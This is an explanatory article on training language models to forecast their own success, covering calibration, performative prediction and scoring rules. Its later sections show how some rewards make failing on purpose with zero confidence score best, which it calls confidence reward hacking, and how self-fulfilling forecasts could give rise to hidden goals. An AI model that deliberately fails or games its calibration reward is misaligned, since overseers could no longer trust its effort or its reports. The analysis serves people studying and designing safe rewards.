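# Does training a model to predict its own success change what it does?

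## What is a model trained on when it predicts its own success?

A language model can estimate how likely it is to solve a mathematics problem before attempting it, or how likely its answer is to be right afterwards. Models do this poorly without specific training, so researchers train them for it. A person or program can use the estimate to decide whether to accept an answer, check it, or send the question to a stronger model.

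A model that predicts its own success is an unusual forecaster because it also produces the outcome. Its forecasts and answers usually come from the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and are often trained with a single reward, so training aimed at the forecasts can also change the answers. The model might become better or worse at solving problems. It might also shift towards answers whose success is easy to predict, including answers that are certain to be wrong.

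In an early example of this training at the AI company Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict, before seeing any proposed answer, whether they could answer a question. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were right as the target. They then fine-tuned the whole model, together with an added output that gave the forecast. They wanted to know how good the forecasts were and how far they carried over to new tasks. How such training affects the answers matters more now that forecasting has become part of the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason.

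### Policies and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities determine how likely each complete output is, given the prompt. The model's policy is the rule that assigns them. If a model solves a problem in about six attempts out of ten, its policy gives a total probability of roughly 0.6 to outputs that contain the right answer.

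In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Correctness-only training, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), scores a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0.

A common algorithm for it is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same question and gives each one an "advantage":

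advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If a model gets two of eight attempts at a problem right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of outputs with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In the basic version, every token in an output receives the same advantage, so if the output ends with a confidence figure, the update raises or lowers the probability of the figure and the reasoning before it together.

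### Confidence and calibration

A model's stated confidence is the probability it writes in its answer that the answer is right. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the answers it marks 0.9 are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

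Suppose a model answers 100 questions. For 60 of them it outputs a confidence of 0.9, and 42 of those answers (70%) are right. For the other 40 it outputs 0.5, and 18 (45%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't show which answers to trust. This model got 60 of its 100 answers right, so it would have had an ECE of zero if it had written 0.6 every time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and reports AUROC alongside ECE. AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. The model in the example scores 0.625, while a model that always writes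 0.6 scores 0.5, the level of chance.

The Brier score can be computed for a single answer, as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. That guarantee applies when the forecaster can't affect the outcome, but a model that writes both the answer and the forecast can improve its score by changing either.

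Correctness-only training gives an answer the same reward whether the model states a confidence of 0.5 or 0.9, so the model has no incentive to lower its confidence in a wrong answer. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, tested the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Before reinforcement learning, it got 25% of its answers right and stated an average confidence of 0.972. After correctness-only training, it got 43% right and stated an average confidence of 0.956. This overconfidence is hard to correct because reinforcement learning can only reward numbers the model writes, and across three models that Wang and colleagues sampled, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5.

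### Four training set-ups

Several quite different procedures go under the name of training a model to judge itself.

The most direct method has the model state its confidence after its answer, in the same output. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) does this in RLCR, where the model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of its own uncertainty and then gives its confidence as a number. The whole output receives a single reward, which is one point for a correct answer minus a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. With this coupled reward, GRPO also penalizes the reasoning when the confidence that follows it is inaccurate.

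Other methods train confidence separately from reasoning. DCPO, from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), splits the output into a reasoning block and a confidence block and trains each on its own reward. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) separates the rewards in a similar way but has the model state its confidence before it answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written number with the relative probability of two reserved tokens and trains that value directly against a target built from correctness.

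A model can also forecast under a separate prompt. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested this without training the models to forecast. Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their probability of success on 1,140 Python tasks under one prompt and wrote the programs under another. Every model overestimated its success rate. *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models* (Kim, Jang and Yang, 2026) added training. For each problem, the model makes 16 attempts under a solution prompt and 8 forecasts under a "meta" prompt. The forecasts cover the pass rate, the length of a correct solution and the mathematical ideas it will need. The pass-rate part of the reward is 0.01 raised to the power of the error, so a perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast that is off by 0.1 scores 0.63, and one that is off by 0.5 scores 0.1. Forecasts are compared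 only with other forecasts, so a solution attempt gets no reward for being predictable.

In a third arrangement, a separate classifier or an extra output makes the forecast. A simple version is a linear probe, a formula fitted to the model's internal activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that such probes can predict success before the model writes anything. Ni and colleagues train a small four-layer network on the activations that the solver produces during its ordinary correctness-only training, without changing the solver's own updates. This arrangement does not improve the model's written confidence, because the better forecast comes from outside the model.

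Whether this kind of training changes the solver depends on which weights it updates. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, using a probe plus adapters (small sets of added weights). With the adapters switched on, the models can no longer answer questions. This is not a problem in their design, because they predict the accuracy of the original model without adapters, but it would be a serious problem if the same network had to both answer questions and predict its accuracy.

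Certainty rewards are higher when the model is more confident. Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), uses "self-certainty" as its only reward. Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, averaged over the tokens in the output. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists several related rewards based on entropy or the probability of the output. All of these rewards are computed from the model's own probabilities.

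A certainty reward does not train a model to predict its own success. A scoring rule penalizes a forecaster whose forecast turns out wrong, but a certainty reward is computed without the outcome, so right and wrong answers with equally peaked probabilities receive the same reward. Such training can still raise accuracy for a while, because confident answers are more often right, and Intuitor matched GRPO on mathematical benchmarks. But the reward keeps favoring confident answers even when confidence no longer tracks correctness. In an example from *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), Intuitor's mean self-certainty rose from 93.74 at the best checkpoint to 101.60 at the last, where the answer was wrong.

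### Three routes from forecast to behaviour

The reward can depend on the outcome that the model forecasts. When one score covers both the answer and the forecast, the model can raise it by making the outcome easier to predict. For example, on a problem it would solve half the time, the model can make a perfect forecast by stating zero confidence and failing deliberately. Whether this raises its total reward depends on how much more reward a correct answer gets. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this behaviour "confidence reward hacking" and includes abstentions that the grader marks wrong. The dependence is milder in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), where accurate self-judgement gets extra weight only among outputs that already do well on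 the task.

Even without such an incentive, training a model to predict its own success can change how it solves problems, because both tasks use shared weights. The training may harm problem-solving, which is called interference, or improve it, which is called positive transfer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) observed a change in behaviour when they fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training improved some narrow self-predictions, but because it also changed the behaviour being predicted, those predictions partly described the model as it was before tuning.

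Finally, a forecast can change what the model does if the model or the training program reads it before or during the attempt. If the model states its confidence first, that number is in the context for every token of the answer. Kim and colleagues also built a faster variant of their method, in which the training program skips problems whose predicted pass rate is consistently 0 or 1 and cuts off attempts that run well past the predicted length. The forecasts then determine which problems the model learns from. Fan and colleagues' method is a borderline case because it uses the forecast only after the attempt. It gives more weight to attempts with surprising outcomes, which affects later attempts but not the current one.

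The set-ups differ in which of these routes they leave open:

| Set-up | What checks the forecast | Forecast score affects the answer's reward | Solver and forecaster share weights | Forecast comes before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the same output, coupled reward | correctness of that answer | yes | yes | no, in RLCR |
| Confidence in the same output, decoupled rewards | correctness, sometimes mixed with the group's pass rate | no | yes | only in some methods |
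| Pass-rate forecast under a separate prompt | share of attempts that are right | no | yes | only if the program uses it |
| Separate classifier or output | correctness | no | depends on which weights the training reaches | only if a program uses it |
| Certainty reward | nothing | there is no forecast to score | there is no separate forecaster | there is no forecast |

### What counts as a change in the policy

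A model's prediction of its own success is part of its output, so a model that writes 0.6 where it used to write 0.9 has technically changed its policy. That change is the purpose of the training. The open question is whether the training also changes the rest of the output.

Comparing a model's accuracy before and after training can miss many changes in its answers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows this for models shrunk to save memory. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In half of those 145, at least 7.2% of the individual items had switched between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Some of that is chance, because the test is so small. But gains and losses can cancel out in the same way after any kind of training,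 and even counting them misses switches from one wrong answer to another.

The model's choice of answer needs a separate check on each question. Refusals also need a separate check, because a refusal and a failed attempt both score 0 under most graders, and *Confidence Before Answering* names refusal and evasiveness as ways for a model to improve its confidence score. Answer length can also change. He and colleagues found that rewarding the probability of the whole output led to very short answers, while entropy-based rewards led to repetitive padding.

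Variety is harder to see because it shows only across repeated attempts. One test compares the success rate of single attempts with the chance that at least one of eight succeeds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, Kim and colleagues' smallest model scored 41.1% on single attempts against 42.3% for ordinary GRPO, a difference within the spread of their samples. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts was 63.8%, against 59.7% for GRPO.

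A KL penalty is meant to limit all of these shifts together. It penalizes the model being trained in proportion to how far its output distribution is from that of a fixed reference model, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The reference is usually an earlier version of the same model. *DeepSeekMath* included a KL penalty, but Damani and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both trained without one.

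The effect of self-prediction is best measured against a model that had the same training without it. Comparing a model before and after RLCR, for example, does not isolate the effect of the confidence term, because training on correctness alone also changes a policy a great deal. The comparison should also account for the computing time that forecasts use. Kim and colleagues compare the two methods at equal running time as well as at equal numbers of steps, because forecasts made up 15.5% of the tokens their model generated in training.

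## When does a forecast change the outcome it forecasts?

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the customer a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to introduce "performative" predictions, which change the thing they predict. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of school districts in the United States that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, a low forecast raises a student's chance of graduating.

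The bank's forecast is self-fulfilling because it pushes the outcome towards what it predicts, while the school's is self-defeating because it pushes the outcome away. A language model's forecast of its own success could do either. After writing that it has a 10% chance of succeeding, a model might give up early or check each step more carefully.

### Stable points and optima

In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution, and the best model is the one with the lowest average loss on it. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. They write D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ, and they define the model's performative risk as its average loss on D(θ).

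When a model's predictions affect the outcomes, "best" can mean two things. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the outcomes that the first model induces. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the outcomes it would itself induce. Retraining on fresh data doesn't change a stable model, but it can change an optimal one.

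A stable point is usually easier to find and check than an optimal one. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that testing for stability requires only the outcomes that one model induces, while testing for optimality requires those that every possible model would induce.

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p(q) = 0.2 + 0.7q when its forecast is q. It succeeds 20% of the time if it forecasts 0 and 90% if it forecasts 1. If we repeatedly retrain the forecaster on the success rate that followed its last forecast, starting from 0, the forecasts run 0.2, 0.34, 0.438 and so on. They converge to q = 0.667, the solution to q = 0.2 + 0.7q, with each round closing 30% of the remaining gap. At that point the forecast equals the success rate, and the expected Brier loss is 0.667 × 0.333 = 0.222.

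A forecaster that allows for its own influence does something else. With the formula for p(q) put in, the expected Brier loss is

0.2 + 0.3q − 0.4q²

The expected Brier score is 0.222 at the stable point but only 0.1 at q = 1, its lowest possible value. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 100%. This forecast is partly self-fulfilling, since it raises success from 67% to 90%, but it is still overconfident by ten percentage points. Someone tracking only accuracy and the Brier score would see both improve as the forecasts became overconfident.

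The curve peaks at q = 0.375. Training that follows the slope downhill takes the forecast to 1 if it starts above the peak and to 0 if it starts below. At 0 the model solves only one problem in five, yet the loss (0.2) is still lower than for the honest forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that performative risk can have a hump like this even when the ordinary loss is bowl-shaped and the forecast's influence on the outcome is weak enough for retraining to converge.

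When a forecast has less influence on the outcome, the optimal forecast is less exaggerated. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of their constants, the probability of heads for one type of coin is p(q) = 0.6 + 0.2q, where q is the forecast. The stable forecast is then 0.75. The optimal forecast is 0.833, at which the coin comes up heads 76.7% of the time. The loss is 0.1875 at the stable forecast and 0.1833 at the optimal one, so exaggeration gains little. Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between stable points and optima, and the bound shrinks as the influence weakens. For the Brier score with a slope of 0.7, the bound is 0.7, which is very loose for a probability. The actual distance in the first example is 0.333.

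### Self-defeating forecasts

Success can also fall as the forecast rises, as in p(q) = 0.9 − 0.7q. This might describe a model that works harder on problems it expects to fail. The stable point is 0.529, and retraining reaches it by overshooting on alternate sides. A low forecast leads to a high success rate, retraining on that rate produces a high forecast, and the high forecast leads to a low success rate.

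| Round of retraining | Forecast when p(q) = 0.2 + 0.7q | Forecast when p(q) = 0.9 − 0.7q |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.270 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.507 | 0.402 |
| 5 | 0.555 | 0.618 |
| 6 | 0.588 | 0.467 |
| limit | 0.667 | 0.529 |

Here a forecaster gains almost nothing by allowing for its own influence. The optimal forecast, 0.521, has the same loss as the stable point to three decimal places (0.249). A confident forecast makes itself less accurate. After a forecast of 1, the model succeeds only 20% of the time, and the loss is 0.8.

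Both sequences converge because the slope is between −1 and 1. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that, with squared loss and linear influence, retraining converges if and only if this condition holds, unless the forecast starts at the stable point. A straight line that keeps probabilities between 0 and 1 cannot have a slope outside the range from −1 to 1, but a threshold can be steeper. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the event happens if the forecast is below one half and does not happen otherwise. No forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

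Hardt also shows how to measure the influence without waiting for retraining to settle. For example, if three successive forecasts are 0, 0.2 and 0.34, the slope is the second change divided by the first, 0.14 / 0.2 = 0.7, and the stable point is 0.2 / (1 − 0.7) = 0.667. The method assumes that each round trains the forecaster fully and that nothing else about the process changes.

Good calibration is not evidence that a forecast has no influence on the outcome. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated when it forecasts 0.667, but the success rate would have been 0.2 if it had forecast 0. More generally, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that shape the data even though no efficient test can tell their predictions from the true outcomes. The influence may also reach only the cases in the training sample. In the worst case that *Performative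 Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses, the sample fulfils the predictions while the wider population negates them, so a forecaster looks better in training than it will in use.

### Why proper scoring rules lose their guarantee

The expected Brier loss splits into two parts:

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the forecaster's error. The second is the unpredictability of the outcome, which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 or 1. If p is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the first part, so it does best by forecasting honestly. If p depends on q, the forecaster can also reduce the second part by making the outcome more predictable.

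Slightly raising an honest forecast barely changes the error term, because that term is at its minimum. The unpredictability term changes at a rate equal to the slope of p(q) times (1 − 2p). That product is zero only if the forecast has no influence or the chance of success is exactly one half. In every other case, a small departure from honesty lowers the loss.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove this for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. For any such rule, there are cases where only one forecast is honest and another scores better. If the forecast's influence on the outcome is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. Chan (2022) reached a similar conclusion for yes-or-no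 questions in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*.

Oesterheld and colleagues find that, with two outcomes and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast can miss the true probability by up to half the slope, for slopes up to 0.5. A slope of 0.5 therefore allows an error of 25 percentage points. The worst error falls for steeper slopes because the outcome follows the forecast more closely. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true distribution was 0.10.

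A different scoring rule can help with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model will succeed. If the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule that makes the error as small as they like. But any such rule must penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and this disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

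More than one forecast may be honest. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's forecast of a bank run that would be accurate if the paper announced 10%, 60% or 90%. Repeated retraining ends at 10% if it starts just below 60%, and at 90% if it starts just above. When a forecaster can choose among honest answers, other preferences can influence its choice. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests that hidden goals could emerge this way, such as a preference for worlds that are easier to predict. It proposes reporting the set of self-fulfilling answers instead of letting the system pick one.

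Another problem arises when a decision determines which forecasts anyone can check. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example with two possible actions. An event follows the first action half the time and the second a quarter of the time, and the decision-maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster gets a Brier loss of 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the event a 20% chance after the first action, the decision-maker takes the second, so the false forecast is never tested. The second action's outcome is also easier to predict, so the loss falls to about 0.19.

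Boeken and colleagues propose to remove the reward for predictability from the score. This requires several outcomes under the same forecast, which are hard to get for a bank run but easy to get for a language model, because it can attempt a problem many times. If the model gets a share s of n attempts right, the score for a forecast q is

(s − q)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

On average, this equals the squared error alone when there are at least two attempts. In the first worked example, the best forecast under this score is the honest one, 0.667.

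Comparing the forecast with the share of right answers, without the subtraction, only partly solves the problem, because the average score still contains the unpredictability term divided by the number of attempts. With 16 attempts, the best forecast in the first example falls from 1 to about 0.79, at which the model succeeds 75% of the time. Kim and colleagues use separate prompts, so the forecast is not in the model's context during its attempts and cannot influence them that way.

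One remedy is to train the forecaster only on occasions when nobody sees its output. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) calls such a forecaster a "counterfactual" oracle. In its experiment, a small network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would come true. The counterfactual oracle avoided this problem by predicting what the profit would be if nobody saw a forecast, and its error fell to zero.

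### Credit for moving the outcome

The examples so far show which forecast scores best, but training may not produce that forecast. That depends on whether the learning algorithm gives the forecaster credit for changing the outcome.

In the first example, the model states a forecast q, makes one attempt, and training adjusts the forecast to reduce the Brier loss. If the adjustment treats the result of the attempt as fixed, its average direction depends only on the gap between the forecast and the chance of success, q − p(q), and it stops at the honest forecast of 0.667. If the adjustment follows the slope of the expected loss, it also accounts for the effect of q on p, and the forecast ends at 0 or 1. Oesterheld and colleagues draw this distinction in machine learning, where differentiating the score of each observed outcome leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions, while policy-gradient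 methods lead to the best-scoring forecasts.

GRPO is a policy-gradient method, so it reinforces high-scoring outputs whatever the cause of the score. If a model writes its confidence before its answer and one reward covers both, the confidence gets credit for any effect it has on the answer. In RLCR, the confidence comes last, so only the answer can get credit for affecting what follows it. By contrast, the part of Fan and colleagues' update that trains the confidence value treats the outcome as fixed.

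The learning algorithm can matter even when the loss stays the same. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study systems that change the distribution of their own future inputs. They call an incentive hidden if some behaviour would improve a learner's score but the learner would not learn it, even with unlimited capacity and training. They built two very simple tests to find out what reveals a hidden incentive.

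In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best prediction for both is zero. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. The learner can therefore accept a higher loss now to make its next task easier. The intended behaviour is to ignore this opportunity.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should defect.

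Under ordinary training, the learners passed both tests because they almost never took up the hidden incentive. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the learners often failed. Each learner still trained only on its immediate loss or reward, but the replacement step favoured those that happened to have made their later tasks easier.

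The Q-learning algorithm, which estimates the value of each action from experience, failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. When such an agent cooperates, it has usually cooperated on the previous move too, so its experience mostly pairs cooperation with the good results of that earlier move, and it credits those results to the current one.

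Krueger and colleagues mostly suppressed the behaviour by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited another. This did not work in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Only learners that were more than 60% accurate showed the extra shift. These are toy environments, and the recommender simulation assumes that recommendations change users, but the results show that the loss alone does not determine whether a learner changes the outcome it predicts. A developer who trains several versions of a language model and keeps the one with the best Brier score is also selecting among learners, which could favour versions whose successes and failures are easier to predict.

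Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward a language model for changing the outcomes it predicts, because the text already exists and the model's predictions can't change it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this kind of training consequence-blind and notes that the assumption that predictions can't affect the training text weakens once models train on text that they or other models produced. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* considers giving language models the prisoner's dilemma test. Prompting results would be hard to interpret, since a model might cooperate only because it was imitating people who plan ahead. Fine-tuning the model on immediate rewards in the test environment would be more informative.

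### One network as forecaster and actor

A bank's forecast changes the outcome only if a loan officer or customer responds to it. When one network both forecasts and acts, training it to forecast can change the outcome even if nobody reads the forecast. In Perdomo and colleagues' notation, θ then includes the weights that solve the problem, so an update meant to improve the forecast can directly change D(θ), the resulting data distribution, as in Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuning.

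Outcomes are also much easier to explore with a language model. A bank would struggle to find an optimum because it would have to try many lending models on real customers. A training program can sample thousands of attempts from a language model in an hour, and reinforcement learning does this anyway. Not knowing how the world would respond usually protects against reaching the best-scoring forecast, but that protection is mostly missing here.

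The convergence results carry over less well. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem requires a loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters (shaped like a bowl in every direction). The Brier score is strongly convex in the forecast but not in a neural network's weights. The solver is also often learning at the same time, so p(q) changes during training. Hardt shows that retraining can still follow a moving target if the influence stays below a fixed limit smaller than 1, but the shortcut of estimating the slope from three successive forecasts no longer works.

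The answer key ties the process to something outside the model. Hardt's analysis of language models trained on a mixture of real and self-generated text shows that a small amount of fixed data helps. If 70% of each round's data comes from the previous model and 30% is real, the model's distance from the real distribution shrinks by 30% per round, but it never shrinks if all the data comes from the previous model. A forecast of whether an answer will be right can likewise be checked against an external standard, while a forecast of the model's own habits, such as how often it will refuse, can be checked only against those habits.

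The answer key does not fix the success rate, however. In the worked examples, the formula p(q) limited what the forecaster could bring about, but a network that also produces the answers can change p without changing q. Certain failure is as easy to forecast as certain success, and it requires only a wrong answer rather than the ability to solve the problem.

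## Can a model score better by failing on purpose?

When one reward covers both the answer and the confidence, a model can forecast its own success perfectly by writing "Unknown", or an answer that is certain to be wrong, and stating zero confidence. For most rewards in use, simple algebra shows whether this earns more than an honest attempt.

"On purpose" doesn't require an intention here. If giving up scores better than trying, training favours giving up.

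### What an honest attempt is worth

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p and honestly states its confidence c as p. Under a pure Brier reward (the negative Brier score), an honest attempt earns −p(1 − p) on average, because the only remaining penalty comes from the unpredictability of the outcome.

A model that fails on purpose and reports zero confidence scores 0, which is better than it would average on any attempt with an uncertain result. Even a model that would solve the problem 99 times in 100 scores slightly lower if it tries. A pure log-loss reward, which gives ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one at confidence c, has the same defect. If a model solves a problem half the time and reports 50% confidence, it averages −0.69, compared with 0 for failing on purpose.

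The obvious repair is to pay for correctness as well. Brier-k is a reward that gives one point for a right answer and subtracts k times the squared error of the confidence:

- a right answer earns 1 − k(1 − c)²
- a wrong answer earns −kc²

An honest attempt now gets an average reward of p − kp(1 − p). RLCR uses k = 1, which gives p², so a better chance of success always means more reward. With k = 2, the average is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. The model then does better with a sure failure, which gets 0. For any k above 1, an honest attempt does better than a sure failure only if p is greater than 1 − 1/k.

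The table gives the average reward for an honest attempt under five reward formulas. "Log-1" is one point for a right answer, minus the log loss. A model that fails on purpose and reports zero confidence gets 0 in every column.

| Chance of success | Correctness only | Pure Brier | Brier-1 (RLCR) | Brier-2 | Log-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
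| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Under Brier-2, a model's best policy is to give up across half the range of difficulty. The change looks mild, and a developer might well choose it for an innocent reason, such as wanting calibration to count for more.

### Which rewards are safe

Damani and colleagues prove that, under the k = 1 reward, the expected reward for any answer is highest when the stated confidence equals that answer's chance of being right. They also prove that, when confidence is set this way, the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

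The proof also works for other proper scoring rules, as long as they are bounded and correctness has enough weight. That weight must be at least as large as the biggest scoring advantage a wrong answer can have over a right one at the same confidence. For the Brier score, the advantage is (1 − c)² − c², or 1 − 2c, which never exceeds 1, so one point for correctness is enough. For log loss it is ln((1 − c)/c), which is 4.6 at a confidence of 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%. It grows without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no fixed bonus for correctness is always enough. Damani and colleagues also warn about two earlier methods that trained on calibration alone. They expect that with these methods, larger models in particular would learn to give wrong answers on purpose, with zero confidence.

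*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, by Tan, Lin and colleagues, covers a wider class of rewards, in which the bonus for a right answer can itself vary with confidence. A right answer earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c). The pair is "non-hackable" if it meets three conditions:

- Interpretability: f rises with confidence and g falls.
- Proper scoring: for any chance of success p, the expected reward is highest when c = p.
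- Best effort: the expected reward of an honest model rises with its chance of success.

Interpretability follows from proper scoring, so only the other two conditions need to be checked separately. The pure Brier reward satisfies proper scoring but not best effort. Correctness-only training meets weaker versions of all three conditions, which allow rewards to stay flat. It gives a model no reason to fail on purpose, but also no reason to state its confidence honestly.

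Tan and colleagues also show that every safe reward can be built from a quiz in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering is worthwhile only with a better than 75% chance of being right. Suppose the model only states a confidence, and the examiner counts its answer whenever that confidence is above t. Averaging the score over many values of t gives a pair of rewards f and g. Any weighting of these values gives a safe reward, and every safe reward has this form, apart from a constant added to each reward in the pair. The constant for right answers must be at least as large as the one for wrong answers.

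RLCR's reward corresponds to a weighting of 2(1 − t), which makes lenient thresholds more common than strict ones. Brier-2 also fits the quiz form, but with the constants the wrong way round. Raising k from 1 (RLCR) to 2 (Brier-2) doubles every reward and then subtracts one point for each right answer.

### The gap between right and wrong

The reward gap is the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one at the same stated confidence. For Brier-k it is

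1 − k(1 − c)² + kc² = 1 + k(2c − 1)

Tan and colleagues prove that, for any proper reward, this gap is also the rate at which an honest model's expected reward rises with its chance of success. The expected reward is cf(c) + (1 − c)g(c), and its derivative is f(c) − g(c) + cf′(c) + (1 − c)g′(c). The last two terms sum to zero because honest confidence maximizes the expected reward. Where the gap is negative, an honest model can therefore raise its expected reward by lowering its chance of success.

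With k = 2, the score for a right answer minus the score for a wrong one is 4c − 1, which is negative when the confidence c is below one quarter. At a confidence of 0.2, a right answer scores −0.28 and a wrong one scores −0.08, so a model that predicts a 20% chance of success scores higher if it fails.

Between one quarter and the threshold of one half from the earlier calculation, a slightly better chance of success raises the reward, but giving up raises it more. A model that solves a problem 40% of the time earns −0.08 on average. It would earn −0.045 at 45%, and 0 by giving up. A small loss of effort at 40% lowers the reward, so a model that could change only gradually would not drift into giving up from there. Language models can switch to giving up in one step, because "Unknown" with zero confidence is a short output that many of them already produce now and then, and reinforcement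 learning needs only a few samples of it.

For example, take a problem that a model solves a quarter of the time, under Brier-2 and GRPO with groups of eight. Seven outputs are honest attempts with a confidence of 0.25, two of them correct, and the eighth is "Unknown" with zero confidence. Right and wrong answers earn the same reward at a confidence of 0.25, so all seven attempts get −0.125, while "Unknown" gets 0. The advantage is +2.65 for "Unknown" and −0.38 for every attempt, including the two correct ones. The update therefore makes only "Unknown" more likely.

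With k = 1, the gap between the scores for a right and a wrong answer is 2c, where c is the stated confidence. The gap is never negative, but it is small on hard problems. At a confidence of 0.05, a right answer scores 0.1 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 more under correctness-only training. Standard GRPO can make up for this because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If one attempt in eight is right and all eight state the same confidence, the right one gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the gap is 1 or 0.1.

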